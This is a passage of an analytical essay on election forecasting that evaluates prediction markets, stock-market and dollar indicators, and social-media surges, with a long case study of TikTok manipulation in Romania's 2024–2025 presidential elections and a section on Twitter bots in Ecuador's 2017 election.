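Bettors made the same mistake in Brazil. The Irish Times' *Lula’s shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, gave Bolsonaro about an 80 percent chance of winning. Their contracts do solve the problem of the three unknowns, because each pays either a dollar or nothing, so T is 1, C is 0, and the formula reduces to S = p. Apart from fees and traders' appetite for risk, the price is the probability. But traders still have to estimate that probability, and they read the same polls as everyone else.

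The argument in the Irish newspaper's headline is limited but fair, because a candidate with a 20 percent chance should win one time in five. The trade press made a weaker defense. *Lula's upset not indicative of prediction market flaws, experts say* (Rybaltowski, 2026) presents the result as evidence that traders can change their minds, but they did so during the count. At 7:20 p.m. on election night, the markets gave Lula a 91 percent chance while he led by only 50.4 to 49.6 (Mendoza, 2026, *Bettors Back Lula at 91%, Expect Close Finish*). Bettors presumably knew which regions had yet to report. Those odds were useful to someone watching the count, but they did not forecast the election.

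Prediction markets got much of their reputation from the 2024 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, Polymarket gave Trump about a 60 percent chance, while the best-known statistical forecasts had the race at almost exactly 50–50, and Trump won. This is weak evidence in the markets' favor, since a single result does little to show whether a 60 percent forecast was better than a 50 percent one. Polymarket also favored Harris to win the popular vote, which she lost.

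The political scientists Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political contracts from the last weeks of the 2024 campaign. Prices pointed to the right outcome in 93 percent of the markets on PredictIt, 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. The most accurate site, PredictIt, had the smallest sums at stake because it limits how much each person may bet. This ranking may not hold, because the three sites offered different contracts and some questions are harder than others. Clinton and Huang also found that prices for the same event differed between sites, which shouldn't last if traders are using all the available information.

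Critics worry that someone could buy contracts to make a candidate look stronger than they are. The economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tested this during the 2000 campaign by placing large bets at random times in the Iowa market. Prices moved but soon returned close to where they had been. They found the same pattern in suspected manipulation of Wall Street's election betting markets before 1944 and of an online market in 2004. In a more recent experiment, however, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 online markets and could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later, though it had partly faded. Markets with more traders, more money and an outside source of probabilities, such as a published forecast, were harder to manipulate. Big national elections have all three, while a small local race may have none.

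It can be hard to tell a manipulator from a trader who knows more than the others. In October 2024 a French trader bet more than 30 million dollars on Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and many observers suspected him of trying to create momentum. He said he thought the polls were underestimating Trump, partly because he had commissioned polls that asked people how their neighbors would vote. If so, the price contained information from his private polls that the public polls lacked.

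Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and the results can be compared with forecasting models. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final odds. G. Elliott Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, so he was grading his own model against its competitors.

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House (%) | Democrats win the Senate (%) |
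|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 98 | 79 |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 96 | 82 |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5 | 76 |
| Kalshi (market) | 94 | 75.5 |
| The Economist (model) | 92 to 93 | about 50 |

Morris uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. For the Senate, Polymarket's score is (1 − 0.76)², or about 0.058 (Morris gives 0.056, presumably from an unrounded price), against 0.043 for FiftyPlusOne. But each chamber has only one result, so the best score automatically goes to whoever was most confident in the Democrats. Morris adds that the model beat Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from August 1, but those are 95 readings of the same two outcomes and count as little more than two tests.

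Individual races are a better test because there are hundreds of them, although the same national mood affects them all. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the *New York Times*, which found that prediction markets did no better than forecasting models for most of the campaign but did better near the end, when "forecasts and polling became stale". In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026), Morris concedes that markets beat his model on individual races in the final days, though not on control of either chamber.

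How markets compare with polls depends on the races chosen. The day after the vote, Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, wrote that markets had largely outperformed late polls in picking the winners of several key races. Three days before it, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) had quoted the *Wall Street Journal* on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Both lists are short and were chosen after the results, so the *Times* analysis deserves more weight. It suggests that prices add information to polls in the last days, when traders can react to news that pollsters have not had time to measure. Traders can also see every published poll and model, whereas a model built only on polls cannot use market prices.

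## Exchange rates and share prices as general rules for calling elections

In 2016 traders used the peso to judge one race, with assumptions made for that race. A bolder claim is that the same simple rule, based on a financial series such as the S&P 500 or the value of the dollar, can predict the winner in election after election. The rule might work because voters punish governments for what the series measures, such as a falling currency that makes imports expensive, or because traders foresee the result and trade on it. The match might also be luck, which is likely if someone searched many series for one that fit.

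These explanations can be told apart to some extent. If voters react to the economy, the link should run in the same direction in many countries. If traders foresee results, the direction should depend on which candidate they think is good for prices. If the match is a coincidence, it should disappear in later elections.

### Falling currencies and incumbents' votes

Quinn, Sattler and Weymouth (2023), in *Do Exchange Rates Influence Voting?*, tested the voter explanation on up to 412 national elections in 59 democracies between 1972 and 2017. They compared the change in the incumbent's vote share with the previous year's change in the *real exchange rate*, which adjusts for price differences between countries. If a currency loses 10 percent of its value while prices at home rise 10 percent more than abroad, the real rate barely moves. They also estimated whether each currency was overvalued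 or undervalued for the country's income per person.

In their simplest model, a real depreciation of 10 percent went with a loss of 1.2 points for the incumbent. They expected the effect to depend on the currency's initial value, because a cheaper currency hurts everyone who buys imports but helps exporters, who suffer most when the currency is very expensive. Their figures for 184 elections in 19 richer democracies fit this. The table applies their estimates to a depreciation of 10 percent.

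| Currency's value beforehand | Change in incumbent's vote (points) |
|---|---|
| In line with income | −4.1 |
| 22 percent overvalued | −1.9 |
| 27 percent overvalued (the US average) | −1.3 |
| 48 percent overvalued | +1.6 |

The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from zero when a currency is overvalued by about 22 to 45 percent. Quinn and colleagues call this range a "safe zone", and 62 percent of the elections in the richer countries fall inside it. They found no effect in countries that pegged their currency to another or used the euro, perhaps because voters there don't hold their own government responsible.

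As a check, the researchers added exchange rate changes from after each election, which cannot have influenced the vote, and found no effect. They also ran survey experiments in August 2020 with 1,000 people in each of five countries. Each respondent saw a scenario in which the currency fell by 10 percent over six months, rose by 10 percent or stayed level, and then said whether they would be more or less likely to vote for the governing party. A falling currency reduced support in Mexico, India, Australia and the United States but raised it in Japan, whose currency was the most overvalued of the five. A rising currency helped the government only in Mexico.

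The experiments assigned scenarios at random, so they are good evidence that a falling currency can change voting intentions. They probably overstate the size of this effect in practice, since the researchers told people about the fall and explained how it affects exports and prices. Even with this explanation, fewer than half of the respondents passed a comprehension check.

The effect is real but too small for a forecaster to rely on. In the simplest model, the exchange rate explains about 3 percent of the variation in incumbents' gains and losses. Incumbents lose 4.8 points on average when the currency has not moved, and 6.0 after a 10 percent depreciation. The nominal rate, which is not adjusted for prices, had no separate effect once the researchers included the real rate. The study gives little reason to expect the dollar to decide American elections, because the dollar is usually in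 the safe zone.

### The S&P 500 in the last three months

Under the best-known rule in the United States, the party in the White House wins a presidential election if the S&P 500 rises in the three months before it and loses if the index falls. Turnquist's *Can Stocks Predict Another Election Outcome?*, written for the brokerage LPL Financial, shows that the rule was right in 20 of 24 elections from 1928 to 2020. The governing party won 12 of the 15 elections that followed a rise and lost eight of the nine that followed a fall.

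Always picking the governing party would have been right in only 13 of those 24 elections, so the rule easily beat that baseline. Sam Stovall of the research firm CFRA, who promotes another version of the rule, said in CBS News' *What one stock market gauge is predicting about the presidential race* (2024) that rising markets and incumbent wins will often coincide because both are common. That explains little of the rule's record, because with 15 rises and 13 wins in 24 elections, the two would agree only about 51 percent of the time if they were unrelated.

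A more plausible reason is that voters who are satisfied with the economy support the status quo and share prices reflect their satisfaction, as two analysts at Comerica Bank argued in Fortune (2024). They also noted that the governing party lost in 1976 and 1980, although the S&P 500 had gained 14.1 percent and 13.4 percent in the year before those elections. In LPL's table, which looks only at the last three months, the index fell by 1 percent before the 1976 vote, so the rule gets that election right. But the argument about satisfied voters is no reason to prefer three months to a year.

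The 2016 election is the rule's most famous success. The index fell by 2.3 percent, and Trump won although Clinton led in the polls. Traders may have expected him to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had found that shares rose when Clinton's chances improved, so falling prices were consistent with better odds for Trump. But such expectations would not produce a general rule about the governing party, because share prices should rise with the challenger's chances if investors prefer the challenger.

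This problem arose in 2020, when strategists read the same rising market in opposite ways. LPL's strategist took it as a good sign for Trump. Goldman Sachs analysts pointed out that shares had been rising since September while the polls moved toward Biden, according to CBS News' *Donald Trump has 87% chance of winning the election*.

The rule also changed its answer several times that autumn.

| Reading in 2020 | Measured from | Change in the S&P 500 (%) | Winner by the rule |
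|---|---|---|---|
| Late September | August 3 | −1.05 | Biden |
| About October 11 | August 3 | about +5 | Trump |
| October 30 | July 31 | −0.04 | Biden |
| November 2 | July 31 | +1.2 | Trump |

CFRA measures the index from the end of July to the end of October. The index fell over that period in 2020 and Biden won, so CFRA counts the year as a success. *The stock market has made its final prediction* (Wieczner, 2020) reported the call on October 30 and put the fall at 0.6 percent. CBS News later put it at 0.04 percent, little more than one point on an index of about 3,270. LPL measures the three months up to election day, when the index was up 2.3 percent, and counts 2020 as a miss. The day after the vote, Advisor Perspectives' *Stock-Market Election Indicator Settles in Trump's Favor* (2020) described the late rally as a comeback for the indicator.

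In 2024 both versions of the rule favored Kamala Harris, but Trump won. The index rose by 3.3 percent between the end of July and the end of October, and Stovall told CBS News that he expected Harris to win. LPL's version also favored her, according to Business Insider's *The incumbent party has historically won if stocks rally into an election* (2024). It has now been right in 20 of 25 elections, but wrong in the last two. The polls favored the eventual winner in 2020 and showed a nearly even race in 2024, so a forecaster who used the rule instead of the polls would have done worse.

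### Three years of share prices

A more careful version of the idea comes from the Socionomics Institute, a private research group founded by the market analyst Robert Prechter. Prechter, Goel and colleagues studied every bid for re-election by a sitting US president. The president's vote margin was larger when share prices had risen more beforehand, according to the abstract in Social Science Space's *How Social Mood Predicts Election Outcomes* (2012). Economic growth also predicted the margin, but not after the model included share prices. Inflation and unemployment had no significant relationship with the margin.

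The researchers attribute this to "social mood", which they think drives both share prices and votes. In the institute's press release (PR Newswire, 2012), Prechter argues that if voters were simply acting on their own finances, growth and unemployment should have mattered at least as much as share prices. The researchers also found the same pattern in periods when few people owned shares, which is reasonable evidence against the idea that voters reward presidents for gains in their own portfolios. It doesn't establish that social mood drives both prices and votes, because share prices also reflect what investors expect from the economy, which voters may be judging too.

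The strength of the relationship depends on the period over which the change in share prices is measured and on which elections are included. CXO Advisory's *Indicators of U.S. Presidential Re-election Results* reports that the change in share prices over three years explained 33 percent of the variation in margins from 1824 to 2008. Changes over one, two and four years explained between 13 and 26 percent. CXO Advisory points out that choosing the best of four windows makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The three-year figure was 19 percent for elections up to 1924 and 46 percent for later ones.

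Prechter and colleagues found no relationship between the market and the result when the president was not running and the party had a new candidate. But in LPL's table, the three-month rule did about as well in those elections (seven right out of eight up to 2020) as in the others (13 out of 16). If Prechter and colleagues are right that the market matters only for sitting presidents, the rule's success in open races was probably luck.

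The institute has since correctly predicted Obama's re-election in 2012. In 2020 it pointed out that when share prices had risen by more than 20 percent in three years, 14 of 16 presidents had won re-election, which would give Trump an 87 percent chance. Prices then fell, and at the end of October the three-year gain was 13.4 percent. The institute called the race a coin flip because five of the nine presidents with gains below 20 percent had won. In San Jose Inside's *How to Forecast the Outcome of an Election* (2020), its research director, Matt Lampert, described this as better than the polls, which had predicted a large Biden win. But although the polls were wrong about the size of Biden's lead, they correctly predicted that he would win, while the institute ended up not predicting a winner.

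The sharp cut-off also made the forecast fragile. On the Dow Jones index, a gain of 20 percent meant a level of 28,052, so a fall of a few percent could move Trump's chance from 87 to 56 percent. The researchers also qualified the forecast by saying that the market was a more reliable guide when gains were spread across many companies, and in 2020 the average share had fallen by 10 percent. Such conditions may be sensible, but adding them after the results are known makes it easier to find a good fit.

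### The value of the dollar

LPL also promotes a rule based on the dollar index, which measures the dollar against a group of major currencies. The rule predicts that the governing party will win if the index falls in the three months before the vote and lose if it rises. It was right in seven of the eight elections from 1988 to 2016, missing only Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996. LPL reasons that investors buy dollars when they are frightened, as in 2008, and sell them when times are good (Mashayekhi, 2020, *What Wall Street's favorite election indicators say about who will win*). CIO's *Why Today's Weaker Dollar May Presage a Trump Re-election* (2020) adds that a weak dollar helps exporters.

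Quinn and colleagues' results give little support to the argument about exporters, because a falling currency usually hurts the governing party or makes no difference. LPL's argument about frightened investors could still hold, since in it the dollar is a sign of trouble rather than something that changes votes.

In 2020 the dollar rule pointed to Trump early in the campaign and to Biden by late September, according to Fox Business' *Dollar's recent direction points to Biden win*. The day before the vote, the dollar index was up 0.6 percent, which pointed to Biden. Fox Business' *Stock market predicts Trump will defeat Biden* noted that the S&P 500 pointed to Trump that same day. The dollar rule was right, but the two rules used together gave no forecast because they conflicted.

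Seven correct calls out of eight is weak evidence. Coin flips would do at least that well 3.5 percent of the time, and the chance doubles to 7 percent because LPL could equally have adopted the opposite rule if a strong dollar had matched the governing party's wins. The count also leaves out three elections, since it starts in 1988 and the dollar index dates from 1973.

Other attempts compare the dollar with individual currencies. *Forecast 09/16/2024* (Stanton, 2024), a weekly assignment for a Harvard course, compares the Democratic vote with the dollar's value against the yen, the yuan, the pound and the euro. The pound and the euro showed no visible relationship, so Stanton built models with only the yen and the yuan. The yen explained 51 percent of the variation in the Democrats' electoral votes across 13 elections, and the yuan explained 68 percent across 10. For 2024, the yen model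 predicted that Harris would lose with about 246 electoral votes, and the yuan model predicted that she would win with about 306. She received 226.

Slow trends probably account for much of the fit. The Democrats did badly in most elections of the 1970s and 1980s, when the yen was cheap, and better afterwards, when it was expensive. Any series that shifted between those two periods would correlate with their vote, even if it had nothing to do with politics.

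The influence may also run from politics to the dollar. Della Corte (2024), in *How can US presidential cycles help predict exchange rates?*, reports that between October 1983 and January 2024 the dollar rose by an average of 4.15 percent a year under Democratic presidents and fell by 1.25 percent a year under Republicans. Della Corte attributes the difference to trade policy, since tariffs invite retaliation and reduce trade, which weakens demand for dollars, and expected Trump's proposed tariffs to weaken the dollar. After Trump returned to office, the dollar index fell by 13 percent from its January 2025 peak before recovering to above 100, according to Fortune (2026). This single episode gives the explanation modest support, and the 40 years of data contain only six periods of one party holding the presidency.

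On average, however, the dollar has been about 6 percent stronger against major currencies under Republicans, according to Walton College's *The Almighty Dollar*. Both findings can hold because Republicans tend to take office when the dollar is high and then see it fall. A forecaster who associates a strong dollar with one party would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether "strong" means high or rising.

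Liu and Shaliastovich (2019), in *Government Policy Approval and Exchange Rates*, found a correlation of 0.52 between presidential approval and the dollar's value against the currencies of other rich countries from 1971 to 2016. High approval also predicted a fall in the dollar over the following years. They argue that both approval and the dollar are high when people expect good policies and a stable economy. This link between a strong dollar and a popular president doesn't support LPL's rule, although LPL uses three-month changes in the dollar rather than its level. Approval ratings are published, so forecasters don't need to infer them from the dollar.

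### How often luck produces a good record

CFRA's version of the share price rule was right in 17 of the 20 elections from 1944 to 2020. The governing party won exactly half of those elections, so a coin is a fair comparison. Twenty coin flips can come out in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely ways. The number of ways to get at least 17 right is 1,140 (for 17) + 190 (for 18) + 20 (for 19) + 1 (for 20), which makes 1,351. The probability is therefore

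1,351 / 1,048,576 = 0.0013

or about one in 780. Stovall told CBS News that he did not think his rule was statistically significant, given how few elections there are. Taken alone, it is. The trouble is that it was never the only candidate. If analysts try 1,000 independent series that are all no better than a coin, the probability that at least one of them gets 17 or more right is

1 − (1 − 0.001288)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.72

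so a record this good would turn up about 72 percent of the time, even though none of the series contains any information.

A thousand possible rules is a plausible number, since 50 share indexes, currencies and economic statistics, each measured over 20 possible periods, would produce that many. Many of these measures would rise and fall together, so the rules would amount to fewer than 1,000 independent tries. But people who publish such rules seldom report how many others they tried.

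Mashayekhi describes one search where the number of measures tried is known. In 2011 the forecaster Nate Silver compared 43 economic measures and found that an index of manufacturing activity had been the best predictor of presidential elections since the Second World War. Even if all 43 had been independent coin flips, the best one would have had an 81 percent chance of being right in at least 12 of the 16 elections up to 2008. In Mashayekhi's simple version of the rule, the governing party wins if the index averages above 50 from January to September. The average was barely above 50 in both 2016 and 2020, and the governing party lost both times.

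To avoid picking a rule that was only lucky, an analyst should choose it using some elections and judge it only on others. Suppose the analyst tests 1,000 coin-flip series on ten elections. About 55 of them will be right at least eight times. In the next ten elections, those 55 will each be right five times on average, because their earlier success was luck. A rule with real information would keep most of its accuracy. The later elections must play no part in choosing the rule, which is hard to guarantee if the analyst already knows who won them.

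Elections held after a rule was published are the safest test of it. LPL's strategists advertised a perfect record for their share price rule from 1984 to 2016, but it has been wrong in both elections since. A coin would miss twice in a row 25 percent of the time, and a rule that is right four times in five would do so 4 percent of the time, so the two misses raise the odds of luck over skill about sixfold. CFRA's version has one hit and one miss, which is much weaker evidence.

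American presidential elections happen only every four years, so this kind of test takes decades. To distinguish a rule that is right 80 percent of the time from a coin flip, one could require at least 12 correct calls in the next 16 elections. A coin flip would pass about 4 percent of the time, and the 80 percent rule would pass about 80 percent of the time. Sixteen elections take 64 years, and the link between share prices and votes could change in that time.

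Analysts can study more elections by including other countries, as Quinn and colleagues did for currencies. They could apply the three-month rule, unchanged, to each democracy's own share index and compare its predictions with the country's polls. Elections held during the same worldwide boom or recession would not be fully independent tests, but a few years of results from dozens of countries would still provide more evidence than the next few American elections.

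## TikTok and the Romanian presidential elections of 2024 and 2025

Online popularity is easier to fake than a rise in the S&P 500, because anyone can buy followers and likes. Online attention is therefore hard to interpret even when it surges just before a vote, as it did in Romania in 2024. On November 24, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had campaigned almost entirely online, won the first round of the presidential election with 22.94 percent of the vote. The last polls had put him fourth or fifth. His main platform was TikTok, a short-video app whose feed consists mostly of clips that an algorithm picks for each user, often from accounts the user doesn't follow.

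### The polls and the surge

The table compares the result with the last two polls. AtlasIntel finished its interviews two days before the vote. Verifield, which was polling for Elena Lasconi's party, finished a day earlier.

| Candidate | AtlasIntel (%) | Verifield (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu (independent) | 8.1 | 10.6 | 22.9 |
| Elena Lasconi (USR, center-right) | 17.8 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
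| Marcel Ciolacu (Social Democrat, prime minister) | 23.7 | 24.5 | 19.1 |
| George Simion (AUR, far right) | 16.9 | 19.0 | 13.9 |
| Nicolae Ciucă (PNL, center-right) | 14.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Mircea Geoană (independent) | 6.9 | 7.9 | 6.3 |

The mean absolute error for these six candidates is 5.0 points for AtlasIntel and 4.1 for Verifield, and Georgescu alone accounts for half of each. The exit polls also put him third, according to Good Authority. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so late decisions can't explain that miss. It happened partly because the exit polls left out Romanians voting abroad, who strongly favored Georgescu.

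Polls registered part of Călin Georgescu's rise. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) puts him below 1 percent around the start of November, at 6.2 percent in polls from November 15 to 20, and at 10.6 percent on November 20 and 21. The first figure exaggerates the climb, since Verifield had him at 4.6 percent at almost the same time.

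His audience on TikTok grew much faster. Alliance4Europe's *Georgescu's Unexpected Win* (2024), a briefing from a group that tracks online manipulation, counts 98 million views for his account between September and November 18. The account gained another 52 million in the following week, roughly six times the earlier weekly rate. VIGINUM, a French government agency, found that his followers and views tripled between November 10 and 24, according to Romania Insider's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*.

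The most quoted figures are larger, but they include days after the vote. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, reports in *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) that Georgescu's followers grew by 2,541 percent in November, although he posted 29 percent fewer videos than in October. Šlerka (2025) notes in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook* that this took the account from about 20,000 followers to more than 540,000. If the number only tripled in the two weeks before the vote, most of the growth came earlier in the month or in the week after he won the first round, when many Romanians were looking him up.

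Views of his hashtags have the same problem. DFRLab counted 1.4 billion views for his twelve main hashtags in early December. According to the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, views jumped to hundreds of millions after November 25. The same hashtags gained another 1.7 billion between December 6 and late January, when no election was under way. Those views are no use for forecasting the vote, because they were a consequence of its result.

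### What the authorities and TikTok found

On December 4, President Klaus Iohannis declassified the security services' notes. The intelligence service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were created in 2016 and had been almost inactive until November 11. Each account had its own IP address, so a search for accounts sharing an address would have missed the network.

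The service also described payments to people whose accounts promoted Georgescu, who had declared that he spent nothing on his campaign. TikTok confirmed that one user, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid such people $381,000 in a month.

The interior ministry described a different campaign, in which about 130 influencers read a script about the ideal president without naming anyone and used the hashtag #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and verticality"). Other accounts, some apparently fake, then wrote Georgescu's name in the comments. Most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting. The ministry had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day, which is hard to reconcile with the intelligence service's report of 25,000 coordinated accounts.

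On December 6, two days before the runoff between Georgescu and Lasconi, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round (Albert, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, 2024). The court cited violations of campaign rules and did not estimate how many votes the online campaign had won. On December 17 the European Commission announced an investigation into whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced risks to the election (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The investigation concerns TikTok's legal duties, so its findings would not show forecasters whether the surge had changed votes.

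TikTok (2024) first reported a network of 78 accounts with 1,781 followers that promoted Georgescu. It later found 4,453 accounts run from Turkey and banned 22,764 more that it linked to them. These accounts posted comments rather than videos and had about three followers each. A seller of fake engagement ran them for a buyer whom TikTok could not identify. They mainly promoted Simion's party, AUR, and to a lesser extent Georgescu. TikTok also removed small networks promoting Ciucă and Geoană.

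Later evidence has supported only part of the official account. The discovery of more than 27,000 fake accounts confirms large-scale manipulation, but most of it was on behalf of a rival party. In 2025, prosecutors charged Peșchir with 265 counts of bribing voters and valued his TikTok gifts at about $879,000.

Romania's interior ministry had called the influencer campaign identical to a Russian operation in Ukraine. But Euronews (2024), citing an investigation by the outlet Snoop.ro, reported that the tax authority had found that the PNL, Ciucă's party, paid for it. The PNL's agency says somebody changed the campaign's hashtag, originally "balance and seriousness", on the platform that recruited the influencers. The platform denies working for Georgescu. The campaign drew 2.4 million views, less than 2 percent of the 150 million on Georgescu's own account.

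Fortune's *EU says it has 'serious indications' Russia used TikTok* (2024) reported the EU's suspicion of Russia. But by late May 2025, according to Šlerka, Romania had published no direct evidence that Russia was behind the TikTok campaign. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece, argued that the declassified notes contained very little concrete evidence of any kind. That criticism is fair regarding Russia's role, but it doesn't account for the fake accounts that TikTok later removed.

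### Fake engagement and real supporters

DFRLab found evidence of automation on several of Georgescu's videos. Shares and saves arrived in regular pulses, whereas human activity is usually more erratic, and on some videos likes rose without a matching rise in views. But the researchers looked at only a handful of videos through a commercial analytics tool, so the regular pulses might partly reflect how often the tool collected its data.

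The evidence that real supporters promoted Georgescu is at least as good. Volunteers coordinated through a channel created in June 2024 on the messaging app Telegram. The channel distributed more than 1,800 photos and videos and directed members to a group for each Romanian county. Its administrators told members to edit every clip before posting it, so that TikTok would not treat it as a copy. TikTok identified 1,183 accounts that put the hashtag #CG11 on all their videos. Only 76 existed purely to promote Georgescu, and most of the others belonged to real people posting voluntarily.

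More than 2.1 million people voted for Georgescu. Fake accounts probably helped real people discover him, because TikTok's algorithm recommends videos that already attract likes and comments. In a Survation poll of Romanians aged 18 to 35, 73 percent said they had seen content about him often or very often. But exposure alone doesn't explain the votes. The largest fake network promoted the party AUR, whose candidate, George Simion, did worse than polls had predicted. Voters were also receptive to Georgescu, since large majorities of young Romanians told pollsters they distrusted politicians.

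### The week before the vote

A forecaster watching TikTok in the last week before the election would have seen Georgescu's audience growing faster than his rivals' and could have correctly concluded that the polls were lagging behind his support. This would have been useful, because extending Verifield's polls alone in a straight line from mid-November to election day gives him about 13 percent, too little to reach the runoff.

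To get from 13 to 23 percent, a forecaster would have needed a rule for converting views into votes, and no earlier Romanian election had provided one. The forecaster would also have had to guess how many of the 52 million views came from abroad, from the same few enthusiasts or from people watching in disbelief. TikTok had about 8.1 million users in Romania, so there were more than six views per user, but this average is a poor guide to how many different people watched.

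The official notes and later investigations mention no numerical forecast from TikTok data published before the vote. The nearest thing was a policy brief by Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank, warning that candidates were advertising on TikTok despite its ban on political ads. It appeared on November 23, 2024, the day before the election, according to an open letter on the website of ApTI, a digital rights group. Few people were paying attention to the subject. Informat.ro's *Snapshot. Viral sau ilegal?* counted 60 references to TikTok in influential Romanian online sources that day and more than 800 on November 27.

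### The 2025 rerun

Romania voted again on May 4 and 18, 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and Simion took over much of his support. The Sun Malaysia's *Romania far right rides TikTok wave in election re-run* reports that Simion had 1.3 million TikTok followers and was already ahead in several polls. He reached the runoff against Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest. Spotmedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over* reports Expert Forum's count of TikTok views from January to April. The table shows each finalist's share of the two men's combined total.

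| | Simion | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok views (millions) | 358.7 | 138 |
| Share of the two candidates' views (%) | 72 | 28 |
| Share of their votes in the first round (%) | 66 | 34 |
| Share of the vote in the runoff (%) | 46.4 | 53.6 |

The split in TikTok views between Simion and Dan came within 6 points of their first-round vote split, but it missed the runoff result by about 26 points and pointed to the wrong winner. Counting only favorable views would have made the forecast worse. All the posts about Simion were positive, while some of those about Dan were hostile, so Dan's share of favorable views was smaller than his 28 percent share of all views. Klarmedia's *TV visibility and social media presence in the race for Cotroceni* (2025) likewise found that Simion got more interaction from fewer posts, especially on TikTok.

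TikTok mostly measured enthusiasm for a first choice, whereas a runoff depends on how everyone else votes. Turnout rose from 53 to 65 percent between the rounds. According to Fodor's *Presidential elections 2025*, Dan finished almost 2 million votes behind Simion in the first round but won the second by 829,589. Many of his new voters presumably wanted to stop Simion and had no reason to follow either man on TikTok. Late polls, which showed a close race, were a much better guide than the 72 to 28 split on TikTok.

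Follower growth was also misleading in the first round. Expert Forum's *The inauthentic network industry* (2025) noted that Victor Ponta, a former prime minister, gained about 100,000 TikTok followers in one week, more than three times as many as Dan gained. Ponta finished fourth with 13 percent of the vote. The same report counted 600 coordinated videos with over 100 million views in 30 days. Of these videos, 270 promoted Simion, who came first, and 180 promoted Crin Antonescu, the governing coalition's candidate, who narrowly missed the runoff.

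### How to manufacture a surge

*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) sorts the suspected tactics of 2024 into fake engagement, undisclosed payments to influencers, and gifts sent during live broadcasts. Fake engagement is cheap. Šlerka's newsroom bought 1,000 likes for a cat video for less than three euros, and they arrived within minutes. The seller charged about 1,700 euros for 100,000 followers, so a following as large as Georgescu's would cost roughly 9,200 euros. Influencers were not expensive either. At the reported rate of 400 lei per 20,000 followers, hiring accounts with a combined 8 million followers for one post each would cost 160,000 lei, or about 32,000 euros.

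Fake comments can also change what real users see. Supporters and automated accounts wrote Georgescu's name under the videos of other candidates, celebrities and news channels, and TikTok's search bar then began to suggest his name to viewers. The Romanian outlet Recorder tested this method with the help of the entrepreneur Levi Elekes. He invented a politician, used software to give a video a million views in an hour, and got TikTok to suggest the fictional name as a search. A forecaster counting searches, views or mentions would have included this fictional politician as a candidate.

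Removing fake activity before making a forecast is difficult. Bovet's team kept only tweets sent from official apps in its 2016 US data, but a volunteer pasting prepared comments by hand would pass that filter. Even TikTok, which has more information about its accounts than outsiders do, didn't ban most of the Turkish network until the second half of December 2024, weeks after the vote.

An online surge also becomes less informative once every campaign knows that people are watching for one, because campaigns without support can copy the signs of it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 candidates, 100 are really gaining support. If half of those 100 surge online, along with 5 percent of the other 900, there are 50 genuine surges and 45 misleading ones, so a candidate who surges has a 53 percent chance of really gaining support. If buying engagement then becomes routine, and 60 percent of the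 rising candidates and half of the others surge, there are 60 genuine surges and 450 misleading ones, and the chance falls to 12 percent.

The use of coordinated fake accounts seems to have become more routine in Romanian politics. Expert Forum's *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025) warned that they were becoming a normal campaign strategy. A year later, Voinea, Hassan and Adamescu's *The government crisis and manipulation on TikTok* (2026) still tracked clusters of coordinated accounts, this time around a government crisis, with no presidential election approaching.

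### New followers in Ecuador

Campaigns were using automated accounts long before TikTok became important. In *Tracking Elections*, Riofrio, Raza and colleagues (2018) studied Twitter during Ecuador's 2017 presidential election. They recorded the followers of political accounts in January and again on February 18, the day before the first round. The last two columns compare each candidate's share of the new followers with the vote.

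| Candidate | Followers in January | Followers on February 18 | Share of new followers (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenín Moreno | 4,462 | 126,791 | 71 | 39.4 |
| Guillermo Lasso | 244,990 | 259,444 | 8 | 28.1 |
| Cynthia Viteri | 99,669 | 117,634 | 10 | 16.3 |
| Paco Moncayo | 10,352 | 22,988 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Abdalá Bucaram | 324,443 | 330,189 | 3 | 4.8 |

Ranking the candidates by total followers puts Bucaram first, though he came fifth. Ranking them by new followers correctly puts Moreno first, but with 71 percent rather than the 39 percent he won, and it places Lasso, who came second, behind Viteri. Moreno beat Lasso in the April runoff by only 51.2 to 48.8 percent.

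Many of the new followers had only recently opened their accounts, which worried the researchers. This is partly to be expected, because an account created in February could not have followed anyone in January. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison accentuates the final period and call for further research. People may also join Twitter because of an election and follow the best-known politicians. The outgoing president, Rafael Correa, was not running but gained almost 125,000 followers, slightly more than Moreno, his party's candidate.

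The study's evidence of automation is stronger. DeBot, a program that looks for accounts whose activity rises and falls together, found 32,672 bots between January and April. Almost 46 percent of them supported Moreno. But the researchers ran DeBot on accounts that used political keywords, not on the candidates' new followers. They showed that bots took part in the campaign, but not that bots caused the jump in followers.

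### Amplification in Moldova
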